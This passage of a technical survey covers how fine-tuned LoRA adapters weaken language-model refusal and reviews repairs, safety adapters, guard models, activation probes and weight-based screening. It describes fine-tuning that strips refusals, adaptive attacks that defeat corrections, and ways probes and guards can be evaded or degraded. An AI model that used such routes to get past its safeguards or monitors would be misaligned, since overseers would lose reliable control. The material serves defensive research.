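Choosing the safest Safe LoRA adapter instead could greatly reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers fell from 6.9 to 2.5 percent, but its accuracy fell from 68.5 to 49.7 percent, not far above the original model's 45.9. With Qwen3-8B on Science10k, even the safest corrected version gave unsafe answers slightly more often than ordinary LoRA and was ten points less accurate.

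### Repairs under one protocol

The disagreements are hard to settle while each paper damages its own models and scores them in its own way. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built SafeTune, a software library that runs many repair methods with the same tests. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 combinations of model and data. The average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. It fell by at most 6 percentage points after fine-tuning on math data and by 26 to 44 points after fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset.

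The next table compares three repairs on four of these models. Task arithmetic adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned weights. This vector is the difference between the original model and a version with extra safety training. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning while limiting conflicts with safety. NPO trains the fine-tuned model away from harmful answers.

| Model and data | Refusal, original | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
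|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and was enough after fine-tuning on math, which had done little damage. Where fine-tuning had removed more refusals, task arithmetic didn't restore the original refusal rate, and the two methods that involve training did better. This suggests that quick corrections fall short for the adapters that most need repair, but the evidence is limited because each method was run only once.

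Several repaired models refuse far more often than the original model did, which is not necessarily an improvement. SafeTune measures over-refusal separately and does not include it in this average.

Testing task skills alongside refusal also showed that a repair called SCRUB reduced accuracy on GSM8K to zero. Safe LoRA, by contrast, raised the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by about as much as SafeGrad, which added 8.9 points. Many methods didn't transfer between model families. Several defenses that act during training, including freezing "safety layers", barely improved on undefended fine-tuning.

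One of SafeTune's case studies resembles a business customer's situation. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that justified decisions by protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent.

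Repairing the weights raised general refusals to 93.5 percent, above the starting point, but 91.7 percent of the lending answers still cited protected attributes. The usual refusal test would have made this repair look complete. Steering the model's activations as it answered lowered the share of lending answers citing protected attributes to 83.3 percent, still worse than before fine-tuning.

### Removing the largest directions

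Lee and colleagues tried a repair that needs no base model and no safety data. Singular value decomposition writes an adapter's update as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are directions in the layer's output and input, and σ is the size of the piece. If brief harmful training mostly produces one or two large changes, deleting the largest pieces should undo it. Deleting two pieces from a rank-16 adapter would leave 14 for its task.

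This worked well at first. The researchers trained adapters for four models on 5 to 100 harmful examples. Wherever the training had removed refusal, deleting the top two pieces of the update brought the refusal rate back to between 76 and 100 percent. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26 percent. But random directions usually account for much less of the update, so this comparison doesn't prove that the top two pieces are specially connected to refusal.

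The success depended on how the adapters had been trained. They changed only the four attention matrices in each block, and training lasted three epochs. With that setup, the repair restored 99 percent of the original refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B. When the adapter changed all seven matrices, as most public adapters do, the repair restored 74 percent. When training lasted eight epochs, the repair restored only 35 percent. A customer could make either change for reasons unrelated to safety.

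Repairing an adapter that has learned a legitimate task is harder still. Lee and colleagues trained nine adapters on mixtures of useful and harmful examples, and deleting the top four pieces of each restored refusal in all nine. Deleting only as many pieces as needed to restore refusal preserved 98 percent of the improvement in the probability of the reference answers. But it preserved only 28 percent of the improvement in word overlap between those answers and the model's output, a loss that a customer would notice.

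The provider also wouldn't know how many pieces to delete. The smallest sufficient number changed with the fraction of the data that was harmful, and the researchers couldn't determine it from their measurements of the update. Deleting too many pieces can make the model overcautious as well as less useful. One version of the repair made the model refuse 98 percent of harmful requests, but also 66 percent of harmless ones.

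### Direction or size?

Every correction described so far can shrink an adapter's update, which leaves the model closer to the original. In the toy layer from the first section, halving the adapter's update restored refusal without changing the update's direction. A correction may therefore appear to target the unsafe part of an adapter when it has only weakened the whole update.

Lee and colleagues tested whether projection helps only because it shrinks the update. They applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to harmful adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with uniformly scaling each original update to the size of the projected one. Against ordinary harmful training, projection restored more refusal than scaling did, so the alignment directions carry some information about what to remove.

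Against two adaptive attacks, the projection did no better than shrinkage. An adaptive attack also defeated the top-two repair. After the correction, there were no refusals and 94 to 98 percent of the answers were still unsafe. This kind of correction isn't a reliable defense for uploaded adapters, where the provider knows nothing about the training, but it remains useful for adapters that lost some safety by accident.

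The same control would help interpret CSULoRA's results. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compare the method with five others but not with plain shrinkage, and their formula can severely shrink most of an update. Providers could easily run the comparison themselves, since lowering the scaling constant α shrinks an adapter without changing anything else. If a customer's adapter performs its task as well at 70 percent strength as at full strength, shrinking it may be the simplest correction available.

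### One patch for many fine-tunes

Instead of removing something from each adapter, a provider could strengthen refusal in the model underneath. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, do this with a rank-one patch:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The vector v is a direction of length 1 in the original chat model's activation space. In the main version, it points from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. The patch increases the component of the layer's output along v by a fraction λ, usually 0.2 for small models. It takes a minute or two to compute, needs no training, and can be applied to any fine-tune of the same original model.

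In the toy layer, v is the third output, the refusal score. The shared weights give the harmful request a score of 0.8, the customer's adapter subtracts 0.4, and the patch adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The total of 0.56 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model refuses again. However, for a user without an adapter, the patch would also raise a borderline request's score from 0.45 to 0.54, so the model would refuse something it used to answer.

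Han and Takahashi tested the patch on fine-tuned models that other people had published, which is closer to the situation of a service that accepts uploads. Before patching, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, on a scale of 0 to 100. One of the eight is the base model, which never had the chat training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6, so the average is a poor guide to any particular download.

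Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B became slightly safer on average, by 0.7 points, but scored 20 points worse on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because they refused more of them. A patch that strengthens refusal is the wrong fix for such models, and a provider would have to measure over-refusal before patching to know that.

On the Llama group, the patch raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little change in over-refusal or general knowledge. On the Qwen group, it raised safety above the original level but caused larger losses on other measures, which varied with how v was chosen. The test requests were not used to build the patch, but they came from the same collections used to derive v, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of requests. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists adaptive attacks.

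The patch is the same for every fine-tune of a model, so a multi-tenant service could add it to the shared weights once, with no extra work per adapter. It would then affect all customers equally, including those whose adapters had done no damage.

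## Keeping safety outside the personal adapter: safety adapters, guard models and probes

The customer's adapter changes the layers that produce refusals, even if the shared model has been patched. A provider can instead move part of the safety work to a separate component, such as another adapter trained for safety, a guard model that reads requests and answers, or a probe that reads the model's activations. The customer's adapter can interfere with some of these components much more than with others.

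### Three adapters instead of one

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, propose a system called Buffer-and-Reinforce for providers that train adapters on customers' data. It uses three LoRA adapters:

- **BufferLoRA** makes the model comply with harmful requests. The provider trains it once, on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, and attaches it only while a customer's adapter is training.
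- **UserLoRA** is the customer's own adapter. It trains while BufferLoRA is attached but frozen.
- **ReinforceLoRA** strengthens refusal. The provider trains it in advance, with BufferLoRA attached, so that it learns to restore refusals in a model that has lost them. Its training data include harmless requests with helpful answers, because without them it learned to refuse everything.

The method protects the model by first making it harmful with BufferLoRA. This works because a model learns little from examples it already reproduces. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the token's raw score has size 1 − p. If BufferLoRA raises the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 0.001 to 0.9, the gradient's size falls from 0.999 to 0.1. UserLoRA then learns little from harmful examples but can still learn from math problems, which BufferLoRA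 wasn't trained on. When the provider removes BufferLoRA, the shared model's refusals return.

Ham and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how strongly training examples push the weights against the direction of safety training. In the lower half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers, both harmful examples and math problems pushed against it. After the researchers made the model harmful, both pushes were close to zero, while the gradients for math in the upper half stayed about as large as before. They chose the layers where the contrast was clearest, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

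After training, the provider combines UserLoRA's update ΔW_U with ReinforceLoRA's update ΔW_R:

W_final = W + ½(ΔW_U + (I − αQQᵀ)ΔW_R)

The columns of Q span the output directions that UserLoRA uses. With α = 0.1, the formula removes a tenth of ReinforceLoRA's update along those directions, to reduce interference with the customer's task. If ReinforceLoRA's update were (3, 4) and UserLoRA used only the first axis, the formula would leave (2.7, 4). The formula then halves both updates. The sum of two rank-32 adapters can have rank 64, so a multi-tenant service would need about twice the usual storage to keep the sum as one adapter.

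### Safety and task results

The researchers trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a mix of math problems and harmful requests with answers. They used a moderation model to classify answers to a separate set of harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama solved 62.8 percent of the math problems, and 19.2 percent of its answers to the harmful requests were rated harmful. The table includes Security Vector, an older method that also attaches a harmful module during training but adds no safety adapter afterward.

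| Method | Harmful answers, 0% harmful data | Harmful answers, 10% | Harmful answers, 50% | Math accuracy, 0% harmful data | Math accuracy, 10% | Math accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 33.0% | 75.2% | 80.7% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 41.6% | 75.1% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Security Vector | 24.3% | 22.1% | 25.3% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 68.7% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |

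The share of harmful training data made almost no difference to how well Buffer-and-Reinforce worked. Even when all the customer's data were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 8.8 percent of the requests, compared with 81.0 percent after ordinary training. Buffer-and-Reinforce also cut harmful answers from 59.1 to 3.0 percent on Gemma-2-9B and from 72.2 to 5.5 percent on Qwen3-4B. It was less effective when another language model reworded the requests to get around refusals. Two such attacks still produced harmful answers in 27 and 20 percent of cases.

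BufferLoRA alone kept harmful answers at 18.0 percent when 10 percent of the data was harmful, close to the original rate. Adding ReinforceLoRA, which makes the model more cautious than it was before, lowered the rate to about 8 percent. The task tests covered math, film review sentiment and news topics, so they didn't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Halving UserLoRA's strength may also have helped, since weakening an adapter can restore refusal by itself, but the main comparisons don't include half-strength UserLoRA alone.

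The extra computing time per customer is small. Preparing the two provider adapters took 30 minutes on one A100 processor. After that, training a customer's adapter took just under four minutes, the same as ordinary LoRA, and merging took 15 seconds.

In the threat model, the customer controls the training data and the provider controls the training process. The provider doesn't know whether the customer's data contain anything harmful, and its own harmful examples come from a different dataset. The setup fits a service that trains per-user adapters from uploaded records, but not one that accepts finished adapters, because BufferLoRA has to be present during training.

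The provider also has to guard BufferLoRA, because with it attached, the model gave harmful answers to 88 percent of the requests. Ham and colleagues therefore recommend strict access controls. A serving error that attached BufferLoRA to a customer's requests would do as much damage as a deliberate attack. A weaker BufferLoRA would be safer to store but protects less well. When the researchers trained it on only 100 examples, the final model gave harmful answers to 20.8 percent of the requests.

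### Safety trained as a separate LoRA

ReinforceLoRA would be of little use if adding safety made the model much less capable. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a safety adapter can leave most abilities intact. The researchers trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, without any general-purpose data, and compared them with models fully fine-tuned on the same examples. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts from a different collection succeeded and how the models scored on the MMLU exam questions.

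| Model | Jailbreak success, original | With safety LoRA | With full fine-tuning | MMLU, original | With safety LoRA | With full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 7.8% | under 0.1% | 70.4 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 54.5 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 7.2% | 0% | 56.8 | 53.4 | 6.3 |

Full fine-tuning stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but badly damaged two of the models, which often refused harmless requests. The adapters stopped most of the jailbreaks, with little loss of ability in Qwen and Llama and a moderate loss in Mistral. Mou and colleagues also trained adapters in three rounds, each with new kinds of jailbreak. Llama's jailbreak rate fell to 10.8 percent after the first round, 5.8 percent after the second and 1.5 percent after the third, while its exam score stayed within a point of the original.

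They explain this by geometry. The main input directions of the safety update had a similarity of less than 0.1 with those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 after full fine-tuning. But chance would also produce a low similarity, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Better evidence that safety is special is that adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights and damaged general abilities more.

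Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested safety adapters with ranks as low as one. On three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a rank-one adapter gave about as much safety as full fine-tuning and mostly preserved performance in math, science and programming. The same method worked poorly on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters.

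They offer a theory based on a simplified linear model. If safety needs rank r₀ and the adapter has a larger rank r, the error added to the old ability is at most about

C × (r − r₀) / d

C is the error of a model without the ability, and d measures how many directions the ability is spread over. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4. The error on an ability with d = 100 then rises by at most about 3 percent of C, while with d = 5 it could rise by 60 percent of C. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning has a high d and following simple instructions has a low one, which would explain the failure. Mou and colleagues' results weaken this explanation, because their safety adapters worked on ordinary chat models. Those models were about five times larger than the one that failed, so size may matter more than reasoning.

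### Safety adapters made to order

Customers may also need different safety rules, depending on their country or their users' ages. Eight rules that can each be on or off give 256 combinations, too many to train a separate adapter for each. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a second network that generates a safety adapter for any chosen combination. This network turns each written rule into a list of numbers, ignores the rules that are switched off, and produces the adapter's matrices A and B from the rest. Every layer uses the same A and B, which makes the adapter much smaller.

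With all policies on, the generated adapter raised the share of safe answers from 71 to 90 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 80 to 98 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave 88 and 94 percent, but in the larger model it used an average of 2,082 tokens per request, compared with 577 for the adapter.

Switching off some policies can affect others. When the researchers switched off the privacy and misinformation policies in the larger model, its reasoning mentioned them 52 and 77 percent less often, respectively, while mentions of the sexual-content policy changed by only 3 percent. But switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies changed mentions of the misinformation policy, which was still on, by 34 percent. Switching off the violence policy had little effect on safety because the original model already refused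 most requests involving violence.

For a service with per-user adapters, this design adds a way to lose safety unnoticed, because a wrong setting would remove a rule without any training. A provider would have to decide which policies customers may switch off and prevent them from changing the rest, such as the universal limits Gârbacea proposes.

### Why separate adapters still interact

Separate files don't mean separate effects. At each adapted layer, the server adds up the contributions of the shared weights, the user's adapter and the safety adapter:

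output = Wx + ΔW_U x + ΔW_S x

The layers above receive only the sum. In the toy layer from the first section, the user's adapter lowers the refusal score from 0.8 to 0.4. A safety adapter that adds 0.2 raises it to 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the model refuses. If further training made the user's adapter subtract 0.56 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.44 and the model would comply, even with the safety adapter unchanged.

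A user's rank-16 adapter has more than enough rank to cancel a rank-one safety adapter exactly if both change the same matrices. Making the two updates orthogonal at one layer doesn't rule out interference, because later layers can combine their effects.

In Ham and colleagues' tests with 10 percent harmful data, the full system gave harmful answers 8.4 percent of the time. When they trained UserLoRA without BufferLoRA but merged in the same ReinforceLoRA, harmful answers rose to 21.8 percent and math accuracy fell from 77.5 to 56.6 percent. They attribute this to UserLoRA absorbing harmful changes, after which the merging formula weakened ReinforceLoRA in the directions where it had to counteract them. A plain average of the two adapters gave only 9.6 percent harmful answers. Removing a tenth of the overlap makes a surprisingly large difference, so this result needs repeating.

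The main experiments of Mou and colleagues, Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and Pathmanathan and Huang test safety adapters without a user adapter. They therefore show that a provider can add safety with little compute, but not that the model will stay safe when a user adapter is also loaded. A provider would have to test each combination of safety adapter and user adapter, just as it would test a user adapter alone.

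### A guard the adapter can't change

A guard model avoids this problem because it has its own weights and runs as a separate program. The customer's adapter can't affect the guard's check of a request, and it can affect the check of an answer only by changing the text the guard reads. An adapter that learned an unusual dialect or a private shorthand might produce answers that the guard doesn't recognize as harmful. Guards also make ordinary mistakes, such as Llama Guard rating single-letter answers as unsafe.

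A guard model's protection lasts only as long as its own weights stay the same. A hospital or bank might want to fine-tune the guard on its own material, as it does the chat model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested the effects of fine-tuning guards in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a paper from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They fine-tuned three guards with low-rank adapters on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used a keyword search to classify its output as refusal, compliance or, if it was neither, ambiguous.

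| Guard | Refusal, original | Refusal, fine-tuned | Ambiguous, original | Ambiguous, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |

IBM's Granite Guardian stopped refusing any requests, which the researchers attribute to its specialization. If a guard stores the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a few directions, training that disturbs those directions can completely destroy its ability to tell them apart.

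The drop from 85 to 0 percent is dramatic, but the evidence is weak because it reflects a change in only 17 answers. The keyword test also seems unsuited to guard models, whose job is to classify requests rather than refuse them. By this measure, the unmodified Llama Guard refused only one prompt in 20, and fine-tuning appeared to improve it. In Granite Guardian, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became almost identical, which might mean that the training broke the model in general, not just its judgment of harm.

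A larger test of WildGuard gives a more believable figure. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent after fine-tuning, measured on prompts from four collections with Llama Guard as the judge. But a provider needs to know how many harmful requests a guard would label safe, and neither test counts these directly. Alpaca also teaches a model to follow instructions, while a customer would more plausibly train a guard on labeled examples from its own field.

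Hossain, Puppala and colleagues propose a training penalty that limits changes to the guard model's activations along safety-related directions. It brought Granite Guardian's refusals back to 75 percent and WildGuard's attack success rate down to 3.6 percent. Still, the simplest precaution is to use one uncustomized guard for everyone, which a provider can test once per version. Giving each customer a separate guard adapter would require the same repeated testing as the chat model.

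### Probes with the adapter on

A probe takes much less compute than a guard model because it uses activations the chat model has already computed. For activations with 4,096 numbers, it needs about 4,096 multiplications per request. But the customer's adapter affects those activations.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of model update, including LoRA adapters and quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Quantization alone did little damage. With LoRA, the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of the 720 cases and dropped below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, in 14 percent. These cases involve only six adapters, each tested with several probes and layers, so the percentages could be quite different for other adapters.

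The damage depended strongly on what the probe was meant to detect. The next table combines all kinds of update, so the figures for LoRA alone would be worse.

| What the probe detects | AUROC, original model | Median change after update | Lost at least 0.05 | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
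| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

Detection in use can fall by more than a small change in AUROC suggests. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests that the first probe caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

These results look worse than those of Cao and colleagues, probably in part because Duan read the last token of the formatted prompt. Cao and colleagues also found large shifts at that token, but their probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. Duan's requests were harder to classify from the start, and the probes covered earlier layers as well.

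Other studies suggest that probes can survive fine-tuning. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that probes in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after fine-tuning attacks, and proposed using them to detect harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that probes trained on a base model often work on its chat version, with exceptions. Scores can also shift toward harmful, as in *DataShield*, where harmful requests got higher harmfulness scores after benign fine-tuning. Because the direction of the shift varies, a provider can't fix a shifted probe by lowering its threshold by the same amount for every adapter.

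Duan found a repair that needs no labeled examples. Realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test. A service would have to do this for every version of every adapter, and the repair wouldn't stop a customer who deliberately trains around the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that attacks optimized against defenses in a model's activations can get past them.

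### Probes on the bare shared model

The provider can also run each request through the shared model with no adapter attached, and apply the probe there. No adapter can then affect the result. The provider trained and tested the probe on this same model, so Duan's figures for the original models indicate how well this would work. Someone could still fool the probe by rewording a request.

The drawback is the extra computation. In multi-tenant serving, the server already computes Wx separately from the adapter's contribution, but this gives the bare model's activations only at the first adapted layer. That layer's output includes the adapter's contribution, so every layer above receives a different x, and the server needs a second pass to compute the bare model's activations there.

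Suppose a request has 600 tokens and the answer has 400. The second pass processes the 600 request tokens again, which adds about 60 percent to the total computation. If the probe reads layer 16 of 32, the server can stop the second pass there, which reduces the extra computation to about 30 percent. Users may notice a smaller percentage increase in delay, because a server can process all the tokens of a request at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time.

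Which method uses less compute depends on how many requests a user sends between adapter updates. If realigning a probe takes 500 prompts per adapter version, a second pass on each request would use less compute for a user who sends 50 requests between updates. For a customer who sends a million, realignment would use far less.

Freezing the lower layers could remove most of the extra computation. If an adapter can't change layers 0 to 17, the activations through layer 17 are identical to the bare model's, and a probe can read them during the normal pass. This would protect the probe, even though freezing those layers didn't preserve refusal after training on a hundred harmful examples. *No Two Devils Alike* suggests that a probe can detect harm from middle-layer activations. None of these papers tests a probe together with frozen lower layers, and a provider would still have to check that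 adapters limited to the upper layers learn their tasks well enough.

A bare-model probe can detect that a request is harmful, but it can't make the adapted model refuse, so the provider has to decide how the server handles flagged requests. The server could block the request or send it to the shared model without the adapter. The shared model would answer or refuse as it did in the developer's tests, and if the probe had raised a false alarm, the user would lose only the personal style of one answer.

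### Flattery, dishonesty and tool use

Safety components outside the personal adapter work best when they can recognize a problem from the text alone. A request for help with a bank robbery is harmful whoever sends it, so a provider can leave much of the screening to a guard model or a probe on the model without the adapter. Flattery, dishonesty and bad judgment in using tools are harder to detect this way because they depend on facts that the request and the answer may not contain.

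If a user shares a business plan and the model calls it excellent, a guard model can't tell whether this is flattery without judging the plan itself. A provider could have the shared model assess a sample of plans without the adapter and check whether the adapted model consistently rates them higher. This would measure a change caused by the adapter, but not flattery that the shared model already had. It would also require a second full answer for each plan, so it suits occasional tests better than every request.

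Dishonesty is harder to detect from outside the model. A guard model can compare an answer with known facts, but a false answer may be an honest mistake. To tell a lie from a mistake, a monitor needs evidence of what the model represented as true when it answered. That evidence is in the adapted model's activations, so the provider can't avoid the adapter's influence by reading the base model's activations without the adapter.

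When the model uses tools, the provider can put some controls outside the model. The program that carries out the model's actions can limit which files it opens, cap its spending, and ask the user before it deletes anything or sends a message. These limits hold whatever the adapter has learned. But an allowed action can still be a mistake, such as sending a correct invoice to the wrong one of two approved customers. Duan's probe for high-stakes situations could help determine when to ask for confirmation, although its training and test examples were synthetic.

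Some evidence suggests that adapters change behavior of this kind. The falling safety scores in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment pointed to less truthful or more biased answers, and Seth and colleagues' loan model cited protected attributes more often. Neither experiment measured flattery or tool use, and the tests of safety adapters and guards in this section don't fill that gap because they mostly count refusals and harmful answers.

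A provider could measure such changes by giving the shared model and each adapted model the same flawed essays, questions with tempting false answers, and simulated tasks with risky tools. Testing the adapter matters more for these behaviors than for openly harmful requests, because a guard model is less likely to catch what the tests miss.

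## Screening adapters by their weights

To test how an adapter behaves, a service has to load it, send it prompts and judge the answers, and repeat this for every new version. If the service could instead tell from the adapter's weights whether refusal had weakened, it could check every file on arrival, without running the model or reading anything the user wrote. The calculation takes little compute, because a rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix it changes.

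This kind of check is especially attractive when the model's output would be illegal. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes it for adapters that make image models produce child sexual abuse material. The main direction of the adapter's weights reveals what subject it learned, so nobody has to generate an image. The same result suggests that a personal adapter's weights could reveal something about the user's data, so inspecting them may not be fully private.

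Some useful checks need very little analysis. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (*Audit Before You Merge*, 2026) checked whether public adapters matched the exact base model they were meant for and whether their updates were large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5 percent of a random sample of 80 passed. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3, and another was so small that it did practically nothing. A service should reject such files, but Aharon and colleagues point out that a harmful adapter can pass both checks.

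### Size, shape and direction

More ambitious methods use the pieces σuvᵀ of an update's singular value decomposition, where v is the input pattern, u the output pattern and σ, the singular value, the strength of the piece. The norm of the update, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), measures its overall size. The stable rank measures how evenly that size is spread over the pieces:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

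It is 1 if a single piece makes up the whole update, and equals the number of pieces if all are equally strong. Direction similarity is the cosine between the update's strongest output pattern, u₁, and that of a reference adapter.

The table compares three adapters for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with X as the reference.

| Adapter | Adds to first output | Adds to second output | Singular values | Norm | Stable rank | Direction similarity to X |
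|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 × first input | 3 × second input | 4, 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Y | 5 × first input | nothing | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 3 × first input | 4 × second input | 4, 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0 |

All three have the same norm. The stable rank distinguishes Y from X, but only the direction distinguishes Z from X.

The provider can't tell from these numbers whether an adapter strengthens or weakens refusal. The adapter in the toy layer from the first section subtracts half of the harmfulness from the refusal score. If it added half instead, the model would become more cautious, but the norm, singular value and stable rank would stay the same. The output direction doesn't help either, because the minus sign can go with either u or v. To find out which way the refusal score moves, the provider also needs to know what activations harmful requests produce, which requires running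 the model. Screening by weights alone can therefore work only if harmful adapters happen to differ from harmless ones in a regular way that a classifier can learn from examples.

### Paul's 38 adapters

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) looked for such a difference in 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were "healthy", trained to imitate the answers people preferred in a public dataset.

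Fourteen others came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight adapters learned to favor the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Paul made another ten without training, by computing directions from the model's activations and writing them straight into the adapter's matrices, a method called steering. The last four were left over from an earlier trial.

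The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Its measurements included the norm, stable rank and direction similarity of the update at every adapted matrix. After being fitted on 23 adapters, it correctly classified all 11 held-out adapters as healthy or drifted. It also perfectly separated every pair of adapter types, including the two kinds of DPO adapter. Direction similarity mattered most, with an average weight ten times that of the shape measurements and thirty times that of the size measurements. Size mainly reflected how long training lasted.

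The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a different method. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, which gives an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.00, where guessing would give 0.5. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method.

However, the steering adapters had broken the model, so it only repeated tokens. Llama Guard rated 99.4 percent of this output unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The reversed ranking may therefore reflect broken adapters rather than a different training method. Nobody knows how the classifier would rate a working adapter trained with a different method.

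Paul also measured harmful compliance on 330 requests. It averaged 11.2 percent for the healthy adapters, 15.3 percent for those trained to be less helpful and 26.6 percent for those trained to be more harmful. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

### Why the perfect scores prove little

The healthy adapters were trained by imitation and the drifted ones by DPO or steering, so the classifier may have detected the training method instead of the harm. There were no healthy DPO adapters to rule this out.

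The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random score would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared settings and a random seed, and within each kind they differed mainly in how long they had trained. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish two particular training runs at various stages. It would have to work on adapters trained with new examples and seeds to show that it detects a harmful objective.

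The correlation of 0.72 is about what we would expect from a score that separates healthy adapters from DPO adapters but doesn't show which DPO adapters are worse. Nearly all healthy adapters had drift scores close to 0, and nearly all DPO adapters had scores close to 1. If the score and harmful compliance both ranked the ten healthy adapters below the fourteen DPO adapters, but ordered the adapters at random within each group, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73. The score also marked the less helpful adapters as drifted, although their harmful compliance was only about 4 points higher than that of the healthy ones.

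Among the adapters trained to be more harmful, the norm did predict harmful compliance almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. But both rose with training time, and a provider could use this relationship only if it already knew that an adapter's training was harmful. A large norm in a customer's adapter may just mean the customer had a lot of data.

The biggest gap for this report's question is the lack of adapters that lost refusal through training on ordinary harmless data, which a provider would most like to catch. Paul made every drifted adapter on purpose. The 120 adapters that Cao and colleagues trained would make a better test, because refusal weakened in only a little over half of them. But a classifier could do well on them just by distinguishing adapters trained on instruction data from those trained on exam questions. A more informative test would be to rank three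 of the Llama-3.1-8B adapters by harmful compliance, since they had the same Alpaca training with different seeds but complied at quite different rates.

### A detector calibrated on harmless data

Lee and colleagues built a simpler detector with a narrower purpose. It was meant to warn when their repair, which deletes the two largest pieces of an update, would fail to restore refusal. It uses the participation ratio, another measure of how evenly an update is spread:

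participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

The detector divides this by the rank, so a perfectly even update scores 1. In the table above, X scores 0.93 and Y scores 0.5.

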